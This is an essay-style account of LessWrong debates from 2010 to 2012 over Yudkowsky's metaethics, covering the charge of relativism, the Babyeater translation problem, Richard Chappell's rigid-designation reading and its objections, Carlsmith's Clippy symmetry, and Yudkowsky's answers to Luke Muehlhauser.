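Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that the cause was a justification. In his view, it is a logical fact that saving the baby is right, and this follows quickly from premises built into the subject of rightness. It is a physical fact that human beings are moved by such logical facts. Both facts are needed to explain why somebody saves the baby, but the physical fact does not make the rescue right. He said that if he thought it did, he would be a relativist, and would have to add that eating babies would be right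 if we wanted to do it.

The distinction is familiar outside ethics. Suppose a juror votes to acquit because the defendant was on a ferry when the murder took place. Suppose also that her father brought her up to care about evidence. Her upbringing helps explain her vote, but it isn't a reason to think the defendant is innocent.

Even so, several people thought that the distinction didn't answer the charge of relativism. One argued, as a commenter had under *No License To Be Human*, that Yudkowsky and the relativist differ only in how they use the word "morality". This commenter thought the relativist's usage had one advantage, since it doesn't assume that the same principles move all humans.

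A different reply was that Yudkowsky had appealed to moral justification too early, since metaethics is where one decides what will count as a moral justification. Yudkowsky said this confused him, because he did not see how anyone could have preferences about what ought to count as a moral justification without already having a moral point of view. He granted that people study their own conclusions to work out their premises, but said they do not build justification from nothing under some higher criterion. He added that the higher criteria people offered him usually turned out to look pretty uninteresting.

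The commenter who took this up described programmers installing a program called Morality in an AI. The AI runs the program, which need not mention humans. But the programmers had to choose which program to install, and they chose by looking, in a sense, at their own brains. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's morality does not depend on humans, but his "metamorality" does.

Yudkowsky could accept this description, because it fits what he had said about causes. The remaining disagreement is whether the programmers' choice needs a defense. He would defend it on moral grounds, by pointing to what would happen to people if the AI ran something else, while Babyeater programmers would defend theirs by pointing to what would happen to the custom of eating babies.

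Standard philosophical definitions support komponisto less than one might expect. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, traditional realists think a word like "right" works like the name of a natural kind such as water, in that all competent speakers use it to refer to the same property. Contextualists think that what it refers to varies with the context in which someone uses it, and relativists think the truth of a moral claim has to be assessed against some set of standards. If all competent speakers use "right" to refer to the same computation, Yudkowsky is a realist by these definitions, however the word came to refer to it.

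But this works only if the Babyeaters have no word that means "right". If they have one, it refers to saving babies when we use it and to eating them when they do, which makes the theory a kind of contextualism. Yudkowsky therefore needs a claim about translation, and other readers challenged that claim.

### The point that Roko had missed

Yudkowsky thought the argument was going nowhere because Roko and a number of other people had completely missed one point. He told Roko that he had got "maybe even 75%" of the points, but not that one. Yudkowsky said it was difficult, and complained that people were making fun of his attempt to explain it through Löb's theorem, as though he had done that on a whim or out of stupidity. He thought his readers owed him the benefit of the doubt by now. He named Nick Tarleton as someone who had understood. A comment elsewhere in the thread said more bluntly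 that the opposition had failed to understand the point rather than disagreed with it.

The reply, evidently from komponisto, was "I have the same feeling, from the other direction." He said that he understood the error Yudkowsky was warning against in *No License To Be Human* and wasn't making it. He objected that "right" names one small and very complicated region in the enormous space of possible computations. Somebody had to single out that region, and he thought Yudkowsky had done so by looking at human brains and liking what he saw. For komponisto, morality is relative because no neutral argument could get a Babyeater or a Pebblesorter interested in that region. He also offered to take Löb's theorem seriously if Yudkowsky needed it again.

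Roko also denied that he had missed the point. He knew that, on Yudkowsky's theory, eating babies would still not be right even if someone altered every human being to enjoy it. He distinguished "the rightness computation that humanity just happens to instantiate" from "whatever computation humanity instantiates", and asked whether he was missing anything else. Roko had correctly drawn the distinction that Yudkowsky had tried to teach with the pill and the two calculators.

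Yudkowsky's response to a commenter who tried to restate the whole theory is the best evidence of what he thought was missing. In the commenter's restatement, the English word "morality" refers to one topic, and calling it "moral" to eat babies is a mistake like calling pandas "lobsters". Once the topic is specified and all other facts are known, people have no more room to disagree about what is right than about whether unmarried men are bachelors. Most possible minds don't care about the topic. They might agree with us about what they should do without being motivated to do it. Humans do care, because of "a rather lucky causal history", much as Pebblesorters care about primes.

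Yudkowsky said that this "sounds mostly good so far", but made some corrections. He said that people have better reasons to think about morality than the fact that they happen to do so. They have moral justifications, which he called valid, moving and heartwarming, and he would rather respond to those than to any transcendent compulsion. He suspected that this was the part Roko still didn't understand. He also wrote that the lucky history wasn't luck at all, and allowed that two people who seem to disagree about morality may occasionally be talking about different subjects.

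If that was the missing quarter, Roko could have understood it and still not accepted it. A commenter immediately asked whether "better" justifications meant better by the moral standard or by some other standard. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see why he would want to use an immoral standard, or why he ought to care about one unconnected to morality. This reply is consistent with everything else he had said, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted a reason to use the moral standard that didn't depend on that standard.

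Some readers were still struggling with the basic distinction. A commenter had proposed that everyone put a prefix on "should", so that "me-should" would refer to the speaker's ultimate values, "you-should" to the listener's and "Americans-should" to those that Americans share. Yudkowsky objected that morality would then cover every possible goal, mostly ways of turning the universe into things like paperclips and cheesecake, with human flourishing far down the list. He thought this subject needed another name, such as "decision theory". A reader called byrnema, who had despaired of understanding him, found the prefixes helpful and asked whether she could translate his statements with "human-right" and "human-moral". She got two replies of yes and one of no. The no was apparently Yudkowsky's, since the next commenter explained to him that byrnema could fix the problem by replacing "human"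 with the written-out list of values, which would stay the same if people changed. This commenter understood why Yudkowsky avoided the prefix, but thought his usage only replaced one confusion with another.

Fixing the list raises the question of when to fix it. Yudkowsky had proposed elsewhere that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Some readers took CEV to be his definition of "right". One pointed out that the result might depend on exactly who is alive, so if "right" is rigid, Yudkowsky would have to name a moment, to the second. The moment would have to be in the past, or people could change what is right by changing the population. Another reader thought CEV was only a good way of estimating what is right, and was asked, "If not CEV, then what?"

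### If the Babyeaters' word is a mistranslation, why not "ética"?

In Yudkowsky's story, humans and Babyeaters talk through computer translation. He told Roko that the computer makes an error when it translates a Babyeater word as "morality". Without the error, the Babyeaters would agree with us about what is moral, and we would agree with them about what is "babyeating". Both would also agree that the two species find different sorts of logical facts compelling.

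One commenter asked what standard Yudkowsky was using when he chose "we mistranslated the word" over "we disagree about morality". By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, someone could say that morality is about protecting freedoms, so when Spaniards talk about duty to the family, the computer has wrongly translated their word as "morality". Without the language difficulty, we and the Spaniards would agree about both what is moral and what is "familydutyhonoring". The commenter considered this absurd because the Spanish word just means "ethics". The commenter then gave an example with no language barrier, in which a defender of slavery says that abolitionists aren't wrong to disagree with him about morality, because they are really talking about something called abolitionism.

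The example of the slaveholder is the more damaging one. The slaveholder could use the theory to avoid ever hearing an argument.

Yudkowsky came closest to an answer when another reader raised a real case. In some places a man may kill a girl because she has been raped, and feel as righteous as someone else would feel about saving her. If brain scans showed both people having the same experience, would they be disagreeing about one subject or talking about two different ones?

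Yudkowsky wrote that the answer depends on whether the killer would still disagree if he knew all the facts and understood the workings of his own mind. If he would, it is futile to pretend that the two are discussing the same subject merely because they share a feeling. One species of alien might see green when it thinks about real numbers, and another when it thinks about ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence. The two species would get nowhere by discussing "that which makes me see green" as if it were one branch of mathematics. He added that working out what such killers would value after learning everything might show some to be perfectly selfish, some to be rescuers of children, and some to be Babyeaters.

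So his standard is whether the disagreement would survive full knowledge. A defender can use it to distinguish the Spaniards from the Babyeaters. People who argue about family duty in English and Spanish share many premises and sometimes change each other's minds, whereas Yudkowsky designed the Babyeaters so that they would never be persuaded. The standard doesn't help the slaveholder, because he can't claim to know that he would still reject abolition once he had learned everything.

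However, nobody can carry out the test. Two people arguing about abortion may or may not be talking about the same thing, depending on where their thinking would end if they could finish it. Yudkowsky advised assuming, as "a sort of courtesy", that other people really are disagreeing with us, and hearing out their arguments. Assuming otherwise would be drastic because it would end the conversation. Someone asked whether he could see why people were annoyed that he had made this courtesy part of his vocabulary.

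Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky would compare the error to translating the Babyeaters' word for their own species as "human". This is a strong reply to the Spanish example, because the two words play the same role in their languages but refer to different creatures. But English also has the word "people", which a translator could correctly use for the Babyeaters. So the disagreement is about whether "right" is more like "human" or more like "people". Ordinary speakers have never had to decide, because they have only talked to one species.

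A third commenter had invented a species for a role-playing game that makes the decision harder. The Zaee have wings, and they think it morally wrong for a mother to keep raising her son once he is ready to fly. She must hand him over to somebody else. Their minds are otherwise mostly like ours, and they readily agree that the rule doesn't apply to human children, who can't fly. Do the Zaee care about morality, or about something that overlaps with it? The sequence suggests checking whether the rule follows from values we share with them and the facts about Zaee childhood. But the answer might be that most of their code is morality and one rule is not, which would be a very odd thing for a translator to report.

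### Treaties, murderers and luck

The word "should" was harder to explain than "right". Suppose a human tells a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons." A commenter asked what this could mean to the Babyeater if "should" refers to the human standard. And when one murderer tells another that they should dump the body in the river, is he just making a factual mistake?

The reply was that the human can say "Let us sign this treaty". Signing is the right thing to do, given that the Babyeaters exist and are dangerous, and it is also the babyeating thing to do, given that humans exist and are dangerous, so each side signs for its own reason. The objector accepted this account of what the speaker means, but thought that "We should sign" is the natural English for it and that Yudkowsky had no business ruling that sentence out. Another commenter suggested a separate "should"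 of rationality, which both species could use, but warned that philosophers would call this *externalism*, the view that morality can require something of you that rationality doesn't, and that some would criticize it.

English already has that other "should". If a technician says you should check the logs to find out why the server crashed, nobody takes it as a moral claim. The treaty and the body in the river are therefore problems for the claim that "should" always expresses morality, but not for a more modest version of the theory that covers only "right" and the moral use of "should".

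A more fundamental objection concerned luck. One commenter argued that if eating babies would have been wrong even had humans evolved to do it, then it took a stupendous amount of luck for us to evolve to care about what is right. Another added, "Either that or there is a shadowy figure." A defender replied that if we had evolved like the Babyeaters, we would have had a word for the output of their algorithm and would have needed another word, such as "babysaving", for what is in fact right. The answer was "Precisely. So it was luck that we instantiate this algorithm ..."

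It is no coincidence that people care about the thing they call "right", because they gave the name to something they already cared about. But judged by that standard, it was fortunate that the creatures who took over the planet cared about children's lives and not about eating children. Yudkowsky had said as much in 2008. When he wrote in 2010 that it wasn't luck at all, he may have meant only that evolution explains the outcome.

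### What moral questions are about

The most probing challenge in the thread concerned the comparison with mathematics. A commenter asked whether "What is rationality?" is a question about physical or logical facts. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly a logical question, one whose premises people can't consciously access and have to infer from which conclusions look good or bad.

The commenter eventually explained the objection to this. When you plan the shortest route to work by picturing a map of the city, you run a computation in your head, but the computation is *about* the city. To this commenter, moral realism meant that the question "What moral premises should I accept?" is also about something outside one's head. On this view, Yudkowsky was like a man who hears that the whole city is a figment of his imagination, answers that there is still a fact about what his imagination computes,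 and keeps calling himself a realist about the route.

Yudkowsky asked where the outside facts were supposed to be, and whether there was a stone tablet somewhere on which he could scrawl graffiti and alter the very fabric of rationality. The commenter didn't know where the facts were, but offered the example of whether P equals NP, which is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The commenter held that the answer doesn't depend on which premises anybody accepts.

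To Yudkowsky this was a perfect example of a logical fact. One needs axioms to say what a computation is, or what the whole numbers are. Someone who chose different axioms would be talking about something other than the whole numbers, and would not have made 2 + 2 equal 5. "Is this starting to sound a little familiar?" he asked, alluding to his similar description of the Babyeaters.

But the commenter pointed out that if a set of axioms doesn't settle whether P equals NP, a researcher working on the question will look for others. So the researcher isn't trying to find out what those particular axioms imply. That search makes sense only if the researcher already has in mind a subject that the axioms are meant to capture. The commenter also thought that aliens in a world without separate objects such as pebbles would still invent the whole numbers, whereas Yudkowsky doesn't expect aliens to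 invent morality.

The commenter had read Yudkowsky correctly and disagreed with him. Yudkowsky can say that moral premises, like those of arithmetic, try to capture something people already have, in this case the standard in their own heads, and that people can capture it badly. The comparison with arithmetic then explains how moral beliefs can be mistaken, but it doesn't show that creatures who have never met would reach the same moral conclusions, as they would in arithmetic. The commenter thought it unlikely that "morality" refers to anything outside us, but wouldn't rule it out, by definition or otherwise.

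### Inside and outside the circle

A commenter asked, "Is there some way in which this is not all fantastically circular?" Psy-Kosh, who was defending Yudkowsky, tried to show that the circularity is harmless. On this account, "Should we care about morality?" means "Is it moral to care about morality?", and the answer is yes. A species that cares only about paperclips would agree with that answer once it had scanned our brains to see what we mean. It would then fight us without disagreeing with us about anything.

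The skeptic wanted to know why anyone should act morally rather than paperclippishly. Psy-Kosh asked what "should" meant there if it wasn't moral, as Yudkowsky had asked Allan in 2008. The skeptic meant reasons that would move a rational agent, but granted that rationality may be one more set of values. The skeptic concluded that, if so, Psy-Kosh had no argument to offer anyone who didn't already share the relevant values, and that the two of them disagreed only about whether to call this a defense of morality or a surrender. Psy-Kosh didn't see what had failed, since "What is 2 + 3?" has a true answer even if some other creature would rather know 6 × 7.

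At about this point one reader gave up, writing "I don't understand two sentences in a row" and adding that they had no such trouble with other topics on the site. They saw no reason to separate words like "good", "better" and "should" from their original meanings, and thought that people who understand something can put it into words. Psy-Kosh protested that the theory is *about* what people ordinarily mean by these words. Both had a point. The theory can be written down, since the restatement that Yudkowsky mostly approved is only a paragraph long. But his defenders kept using "better" and "should" to explain those same words, which didn't help a reader who doubted the explanation.

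Another commenter offered an explanation for this. One can hold that there is a single value system whose verdicts are matters of fact, or that each agent has its own. Someone who holds the second view can still speak as one of those agents and say that there is only one such system, theirs. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky had written the whole sequence "in character (as a human)", which they thought was the wrong way to write about metaethics. A related complaint was that the sequence should have been about the thesis that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, but ended up being about rigid designation.

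Somebody objected that people always write in character, and that anyone who gives "morality" a special definition for metaethics is no longer talking about morality. The reply was that you can use a language to talk about a language. A French grammar written in English can explain how "chat" works without calling any animal a "chat". Yudkowsky does some of this himself when he writes "p-right" for the Pebblesorters, but he refuses to write "h-right" for humans. His critics thought omitting the prefix hid how much the two cases have in common.

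### Carlsmith's version of the symmetry

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later made this complaint more carefully in his essay *Subjectivism and moral authority*. He uses "subjectivist" broadly, for views on which what you should do ultimately depends on what you would care about after ideal reflection. He writes that one can dress up such a view by saying that your word "good" refers rigidly to things like joy, love and beauty. Then you can truly say that joy would still be good even if you valued paperclips. This is close to Yudkowsky's theory. Carlsmith objects that "everything we can say about you can be said, symmetrically, about Clippy", his name for the paperclip maximizer.

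Suppose that you and Clippy find an empty planet. You want to make it a utopia, Clippy wants to make it into paperclips, and neither of you will share or bargain, so you fight. Carlsmith argues that, from a neutral standpoint, this fight is no different from one between Clippy and Staply, which wants staples.

A defender of the sequence can grant the symmetry but question what follows from it. Looking at the fight from neither side requires setting aside the standard by which a utopia is better than a heap of paperclips, so one can no longer see that it is better. This doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally good, since that would also be a moral judgment, and a false one. Clippy can make an argument with the same structure, but it will be about which outcome has more paperclips, and we can agree with it.

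That answer deals with the suggestion that nothing is really better than anything else. Carlsmith also wanted something he calls authority. He imagines coming across a group of men beating a homeless man for fun, and telling them to stop. He would be giving an order that he feels entitled to give, not reporting his preferences or advising the men that they would regret this if they thought it over. He doubts that a subjectivist can explain that entitlement.

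But he doubts that a realist can easily explain it either. Even if the universe did contain a true list of values, with only pleasure on it, telling the men that they were failing to maximize pleasure would still just be giving them information. People don't usually get to order others about merely because the others are making a mistake. So if Yudkowsky's theory lacks an account of authority, komponisto's ineffable stuff would not automatically provide one.

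Carlsmith tentatively suggests that some of the authority comes from norms that agents with very different values all have reason to uphold, because the norms let each of them pursue its own ends without constant fighting. He admits that this doesn't capture what he feels about the beating, which is more as if "God roars in anger". A defender of the sequence could adopt the suggestion without changing what "right" refers to, and could then offer Clippy a reason that doesn't depend on its caring about joy or love. The strength of that reason would depend on what Clippy stands to gain from cooperating. If Clippy is strong enough to take the planet without a bargain, the defender can still truthfully say that taking it would be wrong, but Clippy can agree and take it anyway.

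## Richard Chappell's translation into the philosophy of language, 2011

Richard Chappell, a philosopher then at Princeton, gave the clearest statement of the rigid reading of "right" in a LessWrong comment in early 2011. Readers upvoted it heavily, and at least one found that it made sense of a theory the sequence had left obscure. Chappell himself rejected the theory and had argued against it since 2008.

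### Bob, Sally and abortion

Chappell's original objection was about disagreement. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's "wrong" means "prohibited by Bob's standard", then what he says is true as long as his standard prohibits abortion. Sally can accept that it does without changing her mind about abortion, so she hasn't contradicted him. But people who argue about abortion do contradict each other, so he concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analyzing morality.

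Yudkowsky answered in the post *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He guessed that Chappell had taken Bob's standard to be a list of Bob's opinions, including "abortion is wrong". Yudkowsky meant something more like a short program whose output nobody has finished working out, so Bob can be wrong about what his own standard implies. Bob might falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, be confused about consciousness and therefore about what makes something a person, or have stopped trusting his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still affects his judgement. If Bob's and Sally's standards are similar enough to imply the same answer about abortion, at least one of the two people has made a mistake, and they have something to disagree about.

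Chappell replied in the comments that he meant a different case, in which Bob's standard really does prohibit abortion and Sally's really does allow it. He thought they could still disagree, even if no rational argument would ever move either of them. Yudkowsky had considered this possibility in the post and concluded that two such people would be mistaken in thinking that they disagreed, much as a machine that makes paperclips doesn't disagree with one that makes pencils. But he advised against assuming that other human beings have such different standards. By this point neither man was misreading the other. Chappell thought Yudkowsky's conclusion was a serious problem for the theory, and Yudkowsky accepted it.

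Chappell objected because he thought that morality essentially involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents". Actual people aren't fully reasonable, and perhaps nothing short of brain surgery would change Bob's mind, but Bob could still be wrong by those standards.

A commenter named Carl thought this only moved the problem. He argued that a superintelligent pencil maximizer might understand human ethics perfectly and not care about it. If Chappell called it unreasonable for not caring, he seemed to have built his own morality into the word "reasonable". Chappell replied that he believed in brute facts about what is reasonable and wasn't defining the word. He thought people already rely on such facts outside ethics. For example, someone who expects the future to be unlike the past can follow the rules for updating probabilities perfectly and still reason badly.

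Yudkowsky agreed about such reasoners, as his example in *No License To Be Human* showed later that month. But he didn't think a Pebblesorter who understands everything and keeps sorting pebbles has made a comparable mistake.

### What a word means and why it means it

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's research institute, specialized in metaethics but couldn't work out what position the sequence took. In 2011 he asked other readers of LessWrong for help. Chappell replied with a translation into terms that philosophers already use. Slightly simplified, it makes two claims:

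(i) "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods out in the world, such as people's lives and happiness.

(ii) The word means this because the speaker desires X, Y and Z.

The desires in (ii) are the speaker's *terminal values*, the things they want for their own sake, after some idealization that Chappell called "somewhat mysterious". Philosophers call (i) a semantic claim because it gives a word's meaning, and (ii) a metasemantic claim because it explains how the word came to have that meaning.

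The speaker's desires therefore determine what "right" refers to without being part of its meaning, just as the property of filling lakes and rivers determines what "water" refers to.

Chappell thought readers got confused by moving (ii) into (i), which led them to take "it is right to save the child" to mean "saving the child satisfies my desires". On Chappell's reading, the sentence is about the child and doesn't mention anyone's desires. Yudkowsky had tried to correct the same mistake with the pill, the two calculators and Löb's theorem.

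### KillerRichard

Chappell illustrated this with an imaginary version of himself, KillerRichard, who has the terminal values of a serial killer. Murder would still not be right if Chappell had those values, because anyone who asks whether it would be is using "right" as Chappell actually uses it, for things like life and happiness. But when KillerRichard says "Murder is right!", his statement is true, because his desires have attached the word to something else and he is speaking a slightly different language.

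An old riddle has the same structure. How many legs would a dog have if people called its tail a leg? It would have four, although those people would be speaking truly when they said "Dogs have five legs".

So Chappell and KillerRichard would be talking past each other. Chappell denies that murder promotes life and happiness, and KillerRichard asserts that it promotes the things he cares about most. Both statements are true, though Chappell would presumably still try to stop KillerRichard from murdering anyone.

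### What Chappell liked about the theory

One advantage of the theory is that planting desires that are easy to satisfy, as Yudkowsky's imagined AI did with the craving for iron atoms, doesn't make it right to satisfy them. On Chappell's reading, "right" is fixed by what we actually desire now, or by an idealized version of it.

He also thought the theory fits ordinary moral thinking better than simple subjectivism does. Someone who stops a train to save a child would give the child as the reason, not their own desire to save her. Chappell saw a similarity to the philosopher Mark Schroeder's view, which he recalled roughly, that our reasons lie in what we desire and not in the fact that we desire it.

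Finally, the theory needs nothing outside the natural world, which will appeal to people who find irreducible moral facts "spooky". But Chappell would rather they adopted *error theory*, a view he associated with the philosopher J. L. Mackie. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain, error theorists agree that moral words are supposed to pick out a property but doubt that anything has it. On this view, "murder is wrong" is no truer than "that woman is a witch".

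### The three objections

Chappell still thought the theory ruled out a kind of disagreement that plainly exists. Two people can share the idea of a reason for acting and differ fundamentally about which features of an act provide reasons. According to the theory, if their idealized desires differ, they mean different things by their words.

Philosophers have long made this complaint against subjectivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* cites G. E. Moore's 1912 objection that subjectivism implies that clear cases of moral disagreement are only apparent, because both beliefs can be true. The entry also describes a relativist theory on which "right" means roughly "permitted by my moral standards". Under that theory, two people who share standards can still hold incompatible beliefs about what those standards permit, so the force of Chappell's objection depends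 on how often people's standards differ.

In the discussion that followed, Chappell said that the theory makes moral words behave like "I". If one person says "I am tall" and another replies "No, I am not tall", they haven't disagreed. He thought that an argument about whether someone ought to have an abortion would be a real disagreement, even if both people had worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs. A commenter called lessdazed objected that Chappell was assuming what he needed to show. We can easily imagine intelligent people disagreeing about abortion, but Chappell had replaced "intelligent" with "logically omniscient" without arguing that the disagreement would survive. The criticism is fair, because all the moral arguments anyone has heard were between people who hadn't worked out every consequence of their beliefs, and Yudkowsky can count those as real disagreements.

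Chappell's next objection was about infallibility. If my fundamental values settle what "right" refers to, I can know without investigation that they are right. He found this implausible and thought that moving the subjectivity from (i) to (ii) would "merely shift the lump under the rug".

Chappell's last objection was to (ii) itself. He argued that if it is implausible that "right" *means* what I want, it is also implausible that the word means what it does *because* I want certain things. In an adequately objective theory, he thought, preferences would play no part in determining what "right" refers to.

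### Komponisto's answers

Komponisto, who had made the charge of relativism in 2010, called Chappell's comment an excellent summary but denied that confusing the two levels was the main source of the objections. His own objections had been the ones Chappell was now raising, about infallibility and the role of preferences.

He thought both complaints could be answered. He argued that a metaethics objective enough to satisfy Chappell is impossible, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as humans, and many other possible minds, such as those of Pebblesorters, don't contain it. On infallibility, he replied that people have poor insight into their own minds and can be mistaken about their terminal values. Another commenter added that this uncertainty would make some disagreements look fundamental when they aren't.

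Chappell accepted that people can be wrong about what their fundamental values *are*, but objected that, on this theory, they can't be wrong in thinking that those values, whatever they turn out to be, are right. It is as if a student couldn't remember her exam answers but knew that they were all correct. Chappell thought it obvious that people can doubt even their most carefully considered values. One commenter partly agreed, saying that they could and did question whether coherent extrapolated volition was on the right track. They thought that fixing this would probably mean moving far from Yudkowsky's position.

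Chappell connected his complaint with Moore's *open question argument*. Whatever natural property an act has, including the property of being what my idealized values recommend, it still makes sense to ask whether the act is good. By itself, this doesn't refute the theory, since people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. But before they knew any chemistry, they could be fairly sure that water was whatever filled the lakes and rivers. Chappell argued that nobody can be as sure that "right" refers to whatever they most deeply value.

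### Is a reduced morality still morality?

Komponisto claimed that nothing more objective is possible. Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory. He thought the ordinary concept of morality might require something that doesn't exist, in which case one should admit that there is no morality rather than give the name to something else.

Chappell and lessdazed argued about this using the tooth fairy. If a child finds out that her mother has been taking the teeth from under her pillow and leaving coins, has she discovered that the tooth fairy is her mother, or that there is no tooth fairy? Chappell thought the second, because magic is essential to the idea of a tooth fairy. He said that claiming morality exists "as a computation" was a lot like claiming the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother". Lessdazed replied that no single feature is essential to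 words like these, and that many people already use "moral" without meaning anything magical. People do sometimes keep a word after dropping part of its original meaning. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they had split one.

Chappell said he was arguing only about what people mean, and that his argument left open whether realism or error theory was true. But he did believe in moral facts, and several readers wanted to know what he meant by "reasonable". One described a machine that wants to write the first 1000 Fibonacci numbers, except the 137th, on the Moon in digits a mile high. If you told it the omission was arbitrary, it would ignore you, because listening wouldn't help it get what it wants. The reader asked in what sense the machine was irrational.

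Chappell answered that he was using "rational" in an ordinary, indefinable sense, in which calling a decision irrational is a criticism like calling it crazy or foolish. To anyone without that concept, he could only say "I can't help you". Yudkowsky's defenders were in a similar position in 2010, when a skeptic asked for a reason to be moral that didn't rely on morality. Chappell's theory lets him say that the machine is mistaken and not just different, but he has no more to offer the machine than Yudkowsky does.

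### Muehlhauser's suspicion

Muehlhauser welcomed the translation, writing, "You're speaking my language, thanks!" He said he hoped it was Yudkowsky's view, because he could understand it. He updated his post to say that Chappell's comment had made sense of the theory for him.

Once Chappell understood Yudkowsky's theory, he had doubts about it. He suspected that treating "right" as a rigid designator was a kind of "trick", perhaps an unintended one, that could easily carry over absolutist connotations that no longer applied. Muehlhauser was less worried about Chappell's objection concerning disagreement than about his other two, especially since Yudkowsky's plans for a safe AI might depend on the theory. Muehlhauser later reported that an Oxford philosopher had independently told him in private of the same worry about rigid designation.

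A moral realist who says "Murder would still be wrong even if everybody wanted to murder" is expressing the belief that wrongness doesn't depend on us. The sentence is true under the theory, but only because we hold the meaning of "wrong" fixed while imagining different desires. Similarly, a passenger on a ship could truthfully say, "This spot would still be in the Atlantic even if I had stayed at home," although "this spot" refers to a place in the Atlantic only because the passenger is there.

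The suspicion is justified as a warning, since a reader who hears Yudkowsky say that killing would be wrong whatever anyone wanted may think he has promised more than he has. But the sentence isn't a cheat, because it rules out the view that people could make murder right by changing their desires. Yudkowsky had also said openly in 2008 that his morality wasn't universal.

### Did Yudkowsky accept the translation?

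Yudkowsky gave his own answers in the same 2011 thread and named a different philosophical position as the closest to his. A reader in a later discussion noted that Yudkowsky had never explicitly endorsed Chappell's comment.

Late in 2012 Yudkowsky seemed to reject this reading. In a post about morality and logic, he wrote that several philosophers had compared his position to rigid designation and that he didn't see it that way. He said that someone who thinks of Euclidean geometry on hearing the sound "num-berz" has only attached the sound to a different subject and hasn't made a mistake. He was interested in fairness itself, which he considered a logical thing like a number, rather than in the word "fair".

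Several commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky had misunderstood rigidity, which concerns only how *we* use a word when we talk about other possible situations. If "George Washington" is rigid, that doesn't mean everybody must use the name for the same man, or even that he would have had that name in every situation. Chappell agreed and explained his reading again. On that reading, our desires settle which things our moral concepts pick out, but those things are love, friendship and so on, and most of our desires are not about desires. He asked whether this captured Yudkowsky's view.

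The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, began "This all does sound good to me". But he wanted to say it without the word "reference", since he thought reference must itself consist of something more basic. He was also uneasy about the idea of a story about how moral concepts came to pick out these particular things, which sounded to him like asking how the idea of "the next number" came to pick out the whole numbers. He preferred to say there is a story about how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

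Yudkowsky's endorsement comes with a reservation. In Chappell's version, KillerRichard has a concept of right that works as ours does but refers to something else. Yudkowsky would rather say that the killer isn't thinking about rightness at all and merely uses the same sound for a different subject. If so, nothing in the idea of rightness guarantees that a person's fundamental values are right, which might let Yudkowsky avoid the charge that his view makes people infallible about those values. But something must still explain why a speaker's word "right" stands for one logical standard and not another. If the explanation isn't the speaker's values, Yudkowsky didn't say what it was.

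### Whose desires?

In Chappell's translation, the *speaker's* desires fix what "right" refers to. *The Meaning of Right* leaves this open, and sometimes seems to mean the values that humans share.

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* mostly supports Chappell's choice. In it, Yudkowsky doesn't object to talk of Bob's morality and Sally's morality. He only explains that each is more than a list of opinions. He imagines a very self-aware Sally warning Bob that they may be wrong to think they mean the same thing by "right", since neither can fully inspect their own standard. Bob replies that their standards need only be similar enough to give the same answer on this question. Sally's warning would make little sense if "right" referred by definition to a standard belonging to all humanity.

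But the same post treats a shared standard as more than a coincidence of opinions. Yudkowsky counts even a psychopath as sharing our moral frame of reference if the psychopath, when fully informed, would choose a pill that cured the condition, though he allows that some might refuse it. So he expects different people's standards to converge after much more idealization than the phrase "whatever the speaker desires" suggests.

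If "right" did refer to a standard shared by all humanity, a psychopath who would refuse the pill could really disagree with us, and be wrong, because we would all be talking about that standard. A person could also have fundamental values that weren't right. But humanity as a whole still couldn't be wrong about its fundamental values, and humans still couldn't disagree with Babyeaters about what is right. Chappell's objection to letting preferences settle what the word refers to would also be as strong as before, since the only change would be that the preferences belonged to more people.

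## Yudkowsky's answers to Luke Muehlhauser's questions, 2011

In *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011), Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, said he had read the whole series twice and large parts of it made no sense to him. He took some comfort in knowing that Robin Hanson and Toby Ord had also failed to understand it, even after several rounds of argument with Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser blamed readers' confusion partly on vocabulary. Yudkowsky had got little out of academic philosophy and used his own terms, which a reader could learn only by reading hundreds of posts. Muehlhauser wished Yudkowsky would "just cough up his positions on standard meta-ethical debates", and named four: cognitivism, motivation (does judging an act right make a person want to do it?), the sources of normativity (what could justify saying that anyone ought to do anything?) and moral epistemology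 (how could people find out moral truths?).

Yudkowsky answered these questions, though one commenter thought they were the wrong ones and that anyone who tried to answer them would spend all their time explaining how they were using "hopelessly convoluted standard words".

### The nearest academic view

On cognitivism, he said that moral statements are true or false, but that people don't always use "should" to refer to the same facts. When they use it to refer to different facts, they only appear to disagree.

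On motivation, he said that people are built so that certain facts, some physical and some logical, move them to act, and that these are the facts they are talking about when they talk about morality. Suppose three people are equally hungry and have worked equally hard for a pie. It is a mathematical fact that giving each person a third divides the pie equally, and people find that fact compelling when they have to share the pie. "Fairness" is a name for the facts that compel people in such cases.

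Yudkowsky returned to the pie in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where he separated three causes of an argument about fairness. First, someone may misapply their own standard. If there is only enough pie to keep one of the three people alive, they may conclude that each should get a third and all should starve, when their own idea of equity implies drawing lots. Second, someone may have the facts wrong, for example by thinking that one of the three has no feelings. Third, the people arguing may attach the word "fair" to different functions, in which case they want different things and have no common subject to disagree about.

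He applied the last diagnosis to humans and baby-killing aliens in the 2011 thread. A reader called TheOtherDave asked what difference it made. TheOtherDave said that humans want a baby to have fun, the aliens want to kill it, and these can't both happen to the same baby, and asked what that description left out. Another reader, ata, replied that two sufficiently rational people who disagree have a good chance of settling the matter by argument, whereas those with fundamentally different motives don't. TheOtherDave thought that was worth knowing, but couldn't see what else the word "disagreement" added.

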